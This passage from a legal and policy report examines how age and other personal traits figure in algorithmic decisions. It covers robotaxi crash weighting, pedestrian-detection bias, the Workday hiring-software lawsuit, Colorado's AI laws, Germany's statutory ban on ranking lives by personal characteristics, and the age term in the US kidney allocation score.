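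In San Francisco, the older victims' families would probably have no discrimination claim, because federal age law does not cover the company and the Unruh Act protects only its customers. They would have a much better case under product liability law, because the same software without the discount kills fewer people. In an EU country with no broader discrimination law, the families would also have to rely on product liability.

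In London, the families could try to sue under the Equality Act, and the company would have to justify the discount. It might argue that its aim was to save years of life. But the discount leads to ten more deaths in this example, and the company would have to explain why it could not pursue that aim in a less harmful way, such as by having the system slow down earlier. British courts do not appear to have decided such a case.

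Other laws could apply if the facts were slightly different. If a city operated the fleet with a federal transport grant, the families could invoke the Age Discrimination Act and the equal protection clause, though the equal protection claim would probably fail for the same reason as Murgia's. If the company discounted Black pedestrians instead of older ones, section 1981 might apply, depending on which appeal court's rulings bound the trial judge. If the discount applied to passengers over 70, the company would face a serious risk of liability under both the Unruh Act and the Equality Act.

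### Height, gait and other proxies

A company could delete the age label and still produce much the same result, because a camera can measure height, walking speed and posture, which are related to age. Lim and Taeihagh (2019) point out in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* that an algorithm learning correlations from data can end up penalising pedestrians for their age, gender or health and shifting risk onto those groups.

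A planner with no age rule can still put more risk on older people. Suppose it gives slow walkers a weight of 0.8 and everyone else a weight of 1. If 40% of people over 70 walk slowly, their average weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. If only 5% of younger adults do, their average is 0.99. Walking speed can also be a proxy that favors older people. Older bodies are more fragile, so a harm model that inferred frailty from a slow gait would predict worse injuries, and the planner would steer the car away from older people.

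Some proxies are so close to a protected trait that courts treat them as the trait itself. A council pool in Eastleigh was free to people of pensionable age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so when a couple who were both 61 went swimming, the wife got in free and the husband paid 75p. The council had meant to help people living on pensions, but the House of Lords held in 1990 that it had discriminated directly by sex. By contrast, in 1993 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a 62-year-old whose employer had fired him shortly before his pension rights were due. It ruled that years of service and age are different, even though they usually rise together, so firing him to avoid paying the pension was not in itself age discrimination.

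Walking speed is a much looser proxy than pensionable age. Under British law, a penalty for slow walkers would be indirect discrimination if it put older people at a particular disadvantage and the company could not justify it. American law on indirect discrimination is mostly confined to work, housing and disability access. The equal protection clause and section 1981 require intent, and so does the Unruh Act outside disability cases. An American company that adopted the penalty to give older people less weight would be using age deliberately, but a company that hadn't noticed its model learning the penalty would face little risk of liability under the laws in the table.

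### Pedestrians the car fails to see

A car that detects one group less reliably than others can disadvantage that group even if its planner gives every person a weight of 1. Anyone the car fails to detect is missing from the planner's cost function, which has the same effect as a weight of zero.

In 2019 Martim Brandao tested whether pedestrian detection varies in accuracy with age and sex. He labelled the people in a standard set of photographs as children or adults and as male or female, then examined the 24 best-performing detectors on a leading benchmark. All 24 missed children more often than adults. Differences between men and women were not statistically significant.

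In the same year, Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern divided pedestrians in a large American driving data set into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups, using a six-point scale from dermatology. They found that detectors were about five percentage points less accurate on average for the darker-skinned group. Neither the time of day nor obstructed views explained the gap.

The most extensive study of this kind is by Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues, who published the journal version in 2025. They tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images, with 20,115 labels for age, 16,070 for gender and 3,513 for skin tone.

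| Comparison | First version, 2023 | Journal version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 19.67 points worse for children | Miss rate 20.14 points higher for children |
| Darker and lighter skin | 7.52 points worse for darker skin | Age gap presented as the main problem |
| Women and men | 1.1 points apart | Significant bias at night |

Children's smaller size probably accounts for part of the age gap, since they occupy fewer pixels. The evidence on skin tone is less settled, partly because researchers can label it for far fewer people in street images. All three studies tested research detectors on still images. A robotaxi tracks people over many frames and often has radar and laser sensors, so a 20-point gap in single images does not mean it will miss an extra fifth of the children in its path. The studies also counted people over 70 with other adults, so they did not measure how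 well detectors recognize that group.

In Britain, a company that trained such a detector could face a claim of indirect discrimination even if it didn't mean to disadvantage anyone, provided the act covered pedestrians. In the United States, an injured child's family would do better to sue over the design. They would need to show that a feasible detector would have detected the child, but would not have to prove anything about children as a group.

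### Mobley v. Workday

An age statute does cover hiring, and hiring software has been challenged under it. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers process job applications. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he alleged that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

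Workday is not the employer in these cases, and the employment statutes do not mention software vendors, but they do cover an employer's agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring decisions to Workday. Her ruling concerned indirect discrimination, since Mobley had not given enough detail to suggest that Workday meant to exclude anyone. In June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss claims, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

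The age claim has grown the most. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley in a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

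The lawsuit challenges three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches the employer's requirements, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two companies built them, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that recruiters make the decisions. It adds that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

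The most awkward point for the applicants in Workday's filing is its statement that their expert did not analyse age because the records contain no ages. If software passed 20% of applicants under 40 and 12% of older ones, the older group's pass rate would be only 60% of the younger group's. That would be strong evidence of a disparity, but nobody could calculate those rates without knowing or estimating the applicants' ages. A robotaxi company's records would present the same difficulty because they would not include pedestrians' ages.

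Workday also compared 112 employers that had enabled one of the features with nearly 500 that had not, and found that the people suing reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. Most applications end in rejection or silence, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether older applicants did worse than younger ones.

Even if the applicants prove a disparity, the age statute gives employers a defence if they relied on a "reasonable factor" other than age. The applicants also face a dispute over who can sue. Federal appeal courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the statute allows current employees, but not job applicants, to bring claims of indirect age discrimination. Those decisions do not bind Lin's court in California.

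### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Mobley and the other applicants cannot expect much help from the federal government. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible (quoted in Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has since been closing complaints that depend on this kind of liability.

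The EEOC's strategic plan still lists AI in recruitment and hiring as a priority. But Seyfarth Shaw notes that the order makes it hard for the agency to investigate unintentional discrimination by technology, the kind machine-learning software is most likely to cause. The agency could still pursue an employer that deliberately set its software to reject people over 50.

In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate-impact rules from its regulations on federally funded programmes. DLA Piper's *US federal* reports that the department later concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, are unconstitutional. The law firm still advises employers to keep checking for unequal effects.

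That advice is sensible because a president cannot repeal a statute. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact under Title VII in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the act in 1991. Workers can still sue on their own. Scott (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the EEOC, made the legal argument in a January letter to its chair, Andrea Lucas, and accused the agency of ignoring precedent. He also wrote that the Supreme Court had reaffirmed the theory's constitutionality in housing cases, which slightly overstates the 2015 decision he relied on. That decision interpreted the Fair Housing Act and warned that some uses of disparate impact could raise constitutional problems.

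The constitutional objection is that a company may have to consider race or sex to equalise results. This objection is much weaker for age, because courts review government distinctions by race strictly and distinctions by age leniently. A legislature could therefore require companies to correct an unequal effect on older people with little constitutional risk.

### Colorado's two laws

States can pass their own discrimination laws, and Colorado passed one for AI in 2024, SB 24-205, but it never took effect. The act would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unequal effects based on age.

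Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over its AI act on April 9, 2026. The suit makes six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit two weeks later, arguing that the act violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact by race and sex while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Enforcement was on hold by the end of April, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported.

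On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which replaces Colorado's earlier AI law and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) contrasts the old duty to prevent discrimination with the new law's emphasis on notice. The new law covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. A company that uses such software must tell people beforehand. If the result is unfavourable, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

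Under Colorado's new law, a developer can be liable for violating the state's existing discrimination laws when a customer uses the developer's software as intended and the software materially influences an unlawful decision. Courts will divide the fault between developer and customer, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. Someone in Mobley's position could therefore sue a vendor in Colorado without proving that the vendor was the employer's agent. However, the statute creates no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce the duties to give notice and explanations.

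Those duties are still in dispute. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on October 6, 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies have at least a year after the final rules to comply. Crenshaw also objected that a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind the state. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

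The lawsuit could also resume. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) ordered xAI to file a new request for an injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules under the old act or any replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the challenge might delay the new law. The Justice Department's original argument would be harder to make against the new law, which drops the duty to prevent disparate impact. Federal opposition has continued, however. A July proposal against state AI laws singled out the repealed act, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

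California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's. California's apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, while Colorado's also cover software that assists it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Neither state's list of covered decisions includes driving, but Colorado's law expressly preserves product liability claims. The family of a 75-year-old killed in Denver by a robotaxi that weights lives by age would therefore have to challenge the weighting as a design defect. Germany's road law directly bans such weighting.

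## Germany's ban on ranking lives by personal characteristics

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a manufacturer that wants a permit for a driverless car to declare that its software does not weight human lives by personal characteristics. Parliament took this requirement from the work of an ethics commission, which had relied on a constitutional judgment about shooting down hijacked aircraft.

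### The Ethics Commission's rules

In 2016 the federal transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its 14 members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, the head of the national consumer federation and several professors of law and philosophy. The transport ministry, then known as BMVI, published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Rules 7, 8 and 9 deal with accidents a car can no longer avoid.

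Rule 7 puts human life first, so the software must accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The Commission knew that the rule could have bad results, for example if a car avoided a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It kept the rule because engineers could apply it and it would reduce injuries in most cases.

Rule 8 concerns a choice between one human life and another. The Commission considers such choices too dependent on the situation to be standardised, or to be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. The reasoning comes from German criminal law, under which courts decide whether an act was unlawful and then, separately, whether the person was to blame. In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway wagon away from a crowded passenger train and kills three workers. Welzel did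 not consider the official culpable. But a court judges culpability afterwards, for one person who had seconds to act, while a programmer decides beforehand for every car. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, draws a similar contrast between a human driver at a yellow traffic light, who can in principle decide freely, and an algorithm, which produces a definite result for every situation.

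The Commission also worried about who would make the choice. It described a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to drive off the cliff and die rather than hit the children. If the software decides, the driver's life depends on someone else's ethical judgment, even if that judgment is correct.

Rule 9 makes four statements:

- The software must not distinguish between people by personal features, and the rule names age, gender and physical or mental constitution.
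- It must not offset victims against one another. Offsetting lives means accepting the death of fewer people in order to save more.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The ban on offsetting victims against one another is hard to reconcile with the permission to reduce injuries, because a car that reduces the number of victims will sometimes hit one person instead of three.

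### Dignity and the hijacked aircraft

Article 1(1) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, makes human dignity inviolable. In 2005 the Aviation Security Act let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a passenger plane that terrorists were using as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that provision on 15 February 2006. As the BMVI report summarises the judgment, the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would degrade those sacrificed to mere instruments.

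Supporters of the power had argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The judges answered that the constitution protects life and dignity equally, however long a person has left to live. This is a serious obstacle to an age weight, including one that a company defends by counting the years of life it saves.

The court held, however, that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, because they had created the danger themselves and could end it. The judgment therefore leaves some room to consider a person's responsibility for the danger, which matters for pedestrians who break traffic rules.

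### Why the Commission split over numbers

The Commission thought that writing software in advance might differ from ordering a plane to be shot down, because the programmer does not know who the victims will be. If a program that minimises victims lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in the interest of even the people it later kills. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

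Suppose a car is heading for three people and can swerve only towards a fourth, and whoever it hits will die. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four faces a 75% risk of death if the car stays on course and a 25% risk if it swerves. But a person who usually walks alone is more likely than others to be the fourth, so a policy of swerving may raise her risk while lowering everyone else's. The Commission's condition that the risk must fall "in equal measure" will rarely be met exactly.

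The Commission set out this argument but refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It classified every killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong and rejected any duty to die for others. To explain when a manufacturer is liable, it compared the software to an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything it reasonably could to prevent it.

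The members then considered an exception for cases in which several lives are already in imminent danger. Requiring the course of action in which the fewest people would die seemed reasonable in such cases, but the members could not reach a consensus and recommended further study.

The exception depends on who was in danger before the car acted. If a car heading for three cyclists swerves onto the pavement and kills a pedestrian, it has brought a safe person into the accident. If it is skidding towards all four and can only steer left or right, everyone was already in danger. Software would struggle to apply this distinction, because a car that can still steer endangers everyone within its reach. The exception is also hard to reconcile with the 2006 judgment, in which the court did not allow the state to kill the passengers even though they and the people on the ground were all in imminent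 danger.

### The statute, clause by clause

The government adopted a plan to implement the Commission's rules on 23 August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Legislation followed on 20 May 2021, the date given for the vote in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The Road Traffic Act, available as the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), now allows cars to drive without a human driver in areas that the authorities have approved. Section 1e(2) no. 2 requires each of these cars to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

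- **(a)** Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- **(b)** If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives the protection of human life the highest priority.
- **(c)** If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it applies no further weighting based on personal characteristics.

Clause (a) sets a general aim, and clause (b) turns Rule 7 into law. A legal interest is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property. Clause (b) ranks only life and leaves the order of the other interests to their "importance", although Rule 7 would put preventing a pedestrian's broken leg ahead of preventing damage to a truck.

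Clause (c) adopts the first statement of Rule 9 but leaves out its examples and the ban on offsetting. The clause applies only when every available path endangers someone's life. Danger is enough, so a weight can violate the clause even if nobody is certain to die. The wording would not cover a planner that used age to decide who should risk a broken wrist.

Clause (c) is also hard to apply to ordinary driving, where the same weights determine how much room a car leaves a cyclist. A manufacturer could argue that the clause did not apply because the car could have avoided the danger by slowing down. German traffic rules also require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help, and section 1e requires a driverless car to obey the rules for drivers. The car may therefore have to recognise that a pedestrian is 80 so that it passes her slowly,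 but disregard her age once a collision is unavoidable.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) issues the national operating permit. The manufacturer must give KBA a binding declaration that the car meets all the technical requirements, and repeat the declaration in the operating manual. If KBA later withdraws the permit, an objection or lawsuit does not suspend the withdrawal. A car with EU approval does not need the national permit, but EU rules contain a similar ban on ranking lives by personal characteristics.

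After an accident or near miss, the owner must keep data such as the car's position, speed and software version, and an injured person can demand this data to pursue a claim. The statute's list of required data does not include how the software classified or weighted the people around the car.

The ban does not cover Level 3 cars, which take over the driving but can prompt the driver to resume control. These come under section 1a, which has no equivalent of clause (c). Army, police and rescue vehicles may depart from the technical requirements where their duties make this strictly necessary.

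### The Mercedes remarks and the 2022 decree

Clauses (a) to (c) do not mention the people inside the car. The government filled this gap in June 2022 with a decree on permits and operation. Under the decree, if the car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of other people, it must not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting its occupants.

Lawyers call the principle of saving a car's occupants first the "Mercedes rule", after remarks Christoph von Hugo made about it in 2016. He reasoned that even if a car sacrificed its passenger to spare people on the road, what happened to those people next would still be uncertain. Daimler, Mercedes's parent company, disputed the quotation and added that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh lives, and that choosing one person over another would be illegal in Germany.

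Von Hugo's point about uncertainty does not justify giving passengers a higher weight. If the outcome for a pedestrian is harder to predict than the outcome for a passenger, the car's planner can reflect that in the probabilities while giving both a weight of 1. A passenger weight of 3 would break the decree because it would favour the passenger even if the estimates for both were equally reliable.

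The decree restricts only favouring passengers over pedestrians. It does not forbid a passenger weight of 0.5, which would expose the passenger to as much as twice the pedestrian's risk. The Commission's report suggests equal weights instead, because it rejects any duty for a car's users to sacrifice themselves.

### Four settings under German law

| Setting | Rule 9 (2017) | Statute and decree | Result |
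|---|---|---|---|
| Lower weight for older people | Forbidden | Clause (c) forbids it | Forbidden |
| Steering towards the smaller group | No offsetting, but reducing injuries may be justifiable | Silent | Unclear |
| Lower weight for people who break traffic rules | Not among the named features | No definition of personal characteristics | Unclear |
| Higher weight for occupants | Must not sacrifice people who are not involved | The decree forbids it | Forbidden |

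The age setting is the easiest case. The hypothetical robotaxi that multiplied the risk to people over 70 by 0.8 could not lawfully receive a German permit. Learning the 0.8 from millions of survey answers would not change this, because clause (c) does not distinguish between weights that engineers write and weights that software learns.

A planner that gives everyone a weight of 1 and adds up the expected harm is counting people. Suppose staying on course exposes three pedestrians to a 10% risk of death each, and swerving exposes one cyclist to the same risk. Expected deaths are 0.30 and 0.10, so the car swerves. If German law forbids this, it forbids the simplest form of equal treatment that engineers use. A planner could instead compare only the highest risk to any one person. The two options would then tie at 10%, and the car would stay on course. Over 100 such emergencies, about 20 more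 people would die than if the car swerved.

The law firm CMS notes in its guide *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the law does not explicitly prohibit "quantitative assessments". Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the statute follows a Kantian view, on which nobody may use one person merely as a means to save others. They point to the constitutional court and to the Commission, of which co-author Christoph Lütge was a member.

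The statute's wording favours the manufacturer, because clause (a) requires the system to reduce harm and Parliament knew about Rule 9 but did not adopt its ban on offsetting. But the constitution ranks above the statute, and a court could interpret clause (a) in the light of human dignity. The manufacturer's legal risk would probably be lowest when the car chooses between people already in its path, and highest when it swerves into someone who was not.

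Kriebitz and his co-authors doubt that obeying the law is a personal characteristic like ethnicity, age or body shape, but they leave the question open. Rule 9 lists features of a person, and crossing against a red light is an act. The 2006 judgment offers some support for treating people differently if they create a danger. However, a jaywalker has not attacked anyone, and a car cannot distinguish an adult taking a chance from a child who does not understand the traffic light. The statute is therefore unclear on lawbreaking, the trait for which a learned preference has the most public support. In Bigman and Gray's second study, it was the only trait on which a small majority still wanted unequal treatment.

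### Whether frailty counts

Physical frailty is harder to classify because it can affect the software's decisions through the model that predicts harm. A planner that predicts worse injuries for an 80-year-old will steer away from her even if it weights everyone equally.

A manufacturer could argue that estimating more severe injuries for older people is a prediction, not a weighting. Clause (a) requires the car to reduce harm, and the car can do this better if it can estimate how badly each person would be hurt. An opponent could answer that the planner multiplies severity by weight, so raising the severity estimate for older people has the same effect on the car's path as raising the weight assigned to them. Rule 9 also lists physical constitution among the forbidden features. Parliament left out that list, which could mean that it chose to allow such estimates or simply that it wanted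 a shorter text.

A harm model that includes frailty treats every death as equally bad and only estimates how likely each one is. This is easier to square with the ban's purpose of protecting equal dignity than a discount on older lives. But it also steers the car towards younger and stronger people because of their physical characteristics. Geisslinger's team in Munich avoided the problem by leaving age and gender out of its harm model, which made the predictions less accurate.

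### The right to life against the dignity reading

Most German legal scholars read human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives. Lando Kirchmair, who has analysed Germany's 2021 act, objects that this reading can lead to the loss of lives the state has a duty to protect. He starts from the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights interprets as requiring states to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers, including those of road traffic. Kirchmair concludes that the state cannot leave choices between lives to carmakers, and he criticises the act for not addressing the number of lives at stake.

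He argues that every available rule needs a justification, because people die under each one. In each of 100 hypothetical emergencies, a car is heading for five people, could swerve towards one, and will certainly kill whoever it hits. Cars that always stay on course kill 500 people, cars that choose at random kill about 300, and cars that steer towards the smaller group kill 100. A legislature that forbids the last policy therefore has to justify the additional deaths.

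Kirchmair considers the hijacked plane case a poor guide to traffic because the air force would have deliberately killed particular people, while a car usually compares probabilities of injury. Road users also share a risk, and people who did not know whether they would be in the larger or the smaller group would have reason to prefer the rule that saves more people. He thinks the state's duty to protect life might favour the larger group even when the smaller group is almost certain to die.

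Kirchmair finds some support in *Finogenov v. Russia*. In 2002 Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre where terrorists were holding hundreds of hostages, and many hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of the gas because the hostages had a real chance of survival, although it found that Russia had planned the rescue badly. Kirchmair concedes that the case differs in an important way, because the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered, while a pedestrian killed on the pavement by a swerving car gains nothing from the swerve.

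Article 2 also cannot settle the dispute. It lists the situations in which a state may use lethal force, such as defending someone against unlawful violence, and a traffic dilemma is not among them. The Austrian scholar Iris Eisenberger relies on it to reject software that minimizes deaths. Kirchmair, however, concludes that Article 2 probably neither forbids nor requires such software. His argument therefore gives other European countries a reason not to copy the strict German reading, but it does not show that Germany must abandon it.

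His case is strongest where the car spreads small risks among people who are all on the road. No one has singled out a victim, yet the dignity reading would forbid a calculation that makes almost everyone safer. His case is weakest where the software shifts a nearly certain death onto someone who was safe, because that resembles the order the court struck down. Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the Commission's working group on unavoidable harm, has suggested that lawyers can treat one life as equal to any number of lives only while such decisions remain hypothetical cases in textbooks.

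Both Kirchmair and Kriebitz's team think companies should not fill these gaps themselves. Kriebitz's team argues that companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so, and expects amendments or court decisions to define personal characteristics. They regard the act as a proof of concept, designed mainly for public transport and company fleets in limited areas. They think the open questions will become urgent once private cars drive themselves.

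### No permits yet

The ban has not yet applied to any car with a national permit. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the Bundestag's research service, cites KBA's statement of 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit at level 4, the level the 2021 act covers. Driverless shuttles and taxis were running only as tests. Mercedes and BMW had sold level 3 systems, but both announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and weak demand. Mercedes and Volkswagen planned to launch level 4 robotaxis for business customers during the year.

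Parliament also amended the Road Traffic Act in 2026 but left the ban unchanged. The Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), passed on 26 March, changes only the 2022 decree's section on test permits, so the Mercedes rule remains in force. The act as amended in May 2026 still contains clauses (a) to (c) and still does not define personal characteristics.

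The act requires the transport ministry to evaluate the 2021 rules after the end of 2023 and report the results to parliament. No results appear to be public. The ministry must look in particular at the development of autonomous driving, data protection and the lessons from test permits. The act does not specifically require it to examine how cars choose between lives. The ministry can evaluate the rules again by 2030 if necessary.

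## Age and disability in medical allocation algorithms

Medical regulators have already had to decide when a scoring system may use a patient's age or disability. The formulas that hospitals and transplant networks use to ration kidneys and ventilators have led to civil rights complaints in the United States and constitutional rulings in Germany. Most of the disputes are about whether a formula uses age or disability to predict how much a patient would benefit from treatment or to rank the worth of the patient's life.

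### A survey that broke ties between patients

A patient who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but has the wrong blood type. A kidney exchange finds other pairs with the same problem and swaps their donors. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used survey answers to decide who should receive a kidney when an exchange could not match everyone.

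The researchers first asked 100 online workers which attributes should and should not count. Age came first, with 80 answers in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Habits such as diet and drinking came next with 53 answers in favour, followed by general health with 44. The researchers combined these attributes into eight imaginary patients. Another 289 people then chose which patient should get a single kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs.

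| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, no other illness | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, no other illness | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, no other illness | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
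| 70, drinks heavily, no other illness | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The weights come from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams. If two patients have weights pᵢ and pⱼ, the chance that a respondent chooses the first is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

For two patients who rarely drink and have no other illness, one aged 30 and the other 70, this gives 1 / 1.070, or about 93% in favour of the younger one. The younger patient's weight is 14 times as large, but the researchers never asked survey respondents whether they would save one young patient instead of two old ones. The researchers therefore used the weights only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest number of transplants possible, then picks the solution with the highest total weight among those that reach this number.

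In 20 simulations of a five-year exchange, every type of patient had about a 62% chance of a match without the weights. With the weights, the overall rate stayed the same, but the exchange matched the highest-weighted type nearly twice as often as the lowest-weighted type. The weights mainly affected hard-to-match pairs, such as those whose patient has blood type O and can accept a kidney only from a type O donor.

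The results were almost the same when the team replaced the weights with evenly spaced values from 1 down to 0.993. Even if the healthy 70-year-old has a weight of 0.997, the tie-breaker gives the kidney to the healthy 30-year-old whenever the two are tied. A designer therefore cannot make an age preference mild by setting the weights close together.

Freedman and her co-authors do not recommend using these weights on real patients. They would want doctors, patients and policymakers to be involved, and experts to advise on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. Respondents may have ranked that patient lower because they expected her to die sooner, or because they thought a healthy person deserved the kidney more. The weight of 0.236 does not separate these reasons. Existing practice is not much clearer, since a committee sets the US national exchange's priorities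 in what a follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), calls an "opaque and ad-hoc fashion".

### How age stayed in the American kidney score

Most kidneys from deceased donors in the United States used to go to whoever had waited longest. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, began reviewing this system in 2003. Some patients were dying with transplanted kidneys that could have worked for many more years, while younger patients outlived theirs and needed another transplant.

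The first serious alternative would have ranked everyone by life-years from transplant, the extra years a patient could expect to live with a particular kidney rather than on dialysis. According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012), its kidney committee dropped the idea because it was too complicated. A patient's place in the queue could change sharply from one kidney to the next, and hospitals would not know whom to prepare for surgery.

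In February 2011 the committee suggested a simpler plan, which would give priority for most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross called the changes age discrimination, as Yee reports in *Younger patients would get best organs under kidney transplant program*. She predicted that nobody over 50 would ever get one of the best kidneys. OPTN slides from a board meeting that June show more support from professional organisations than from patient groups. The committee took legal advice and abandoned age matching.

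It replaced age matching with a score for estimated post-transplant survival, which came into use in December 2014. For a patient without diabetes, the formula is

raw score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.398 × T + 0.315 × ln(D + 1) + 0.130 × N

T is 1 if the patient has had an organ transplant before, D is the number of years on dialysis, and N is 1 if dialysis has not started. Years of age before 25 add nothing to the score. Diabetes adds 1.262 and reduces some of the other weights. A lower score means a longer expected life. A previous transplant raises the score as much as eight and a half years of age.

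The network converts the raw score into a percentile of the waiting list. Adults in the best 20% get priority for the best 20% of kidneys, and the score isn't used to allocate the rest. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives the example of a 52-year-old with no diabetes, dialysis or earlier transplant. Her raw score of 1.44 puts her at 18%, so she gets priority. A 22-year-old with diabetes, two earlier transplants and almost seven years of dialysis has a raw score of 1.87, which puts him at 32%, so he doesn't get priority.

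Ross's prediction was therefore too pessimistic about people in their early fifties, but the formula still contains an age limit. The two examples suggest that the cutoff for the top 20% is a raw score of about 1.5. The age term alone exceeds that score at age 57, so people in their late fifties and older have almost no chance of priority, however healthy they are.

The committee expected the whole reform to add 8,380 years of life annually, an increase of about 6%. The score is a modest predictor, correctly identifying which of two recipients will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding every other available medical factor would raise this only to about 72%. In early 2025, OPTN (2025) was still developing a points system to replace the present rules.

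### Why a formula passed and an age band failed

Transplant centres receive federal money, so they must obey the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which allows some uses of age that a programme needs for its normal operation. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out the conditions in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Age in Programs or Activities*, its regulations under the act. A programme may use age in place of another characteristic if it must know that characteristic, age is a reasonable measure of it, and measuring it directly for each person is impractical.

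In *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, Eidelson (2013) quotes the government's advice to the kidney committee. The government said the 15-year band "appeared to be arbitrary" because a patient 16 years older or younger than the donor is not very different clinically from one 14 years older or younger. It accepted the use of age in the survival score as "a suitable proxy for variables such as cardiovascular disease", which the network's records did not contain. Eidelson attributes this advice to HHS, but the committee's chair, John Friedewald, told KFF Health News that the objection came from the Justice Department.

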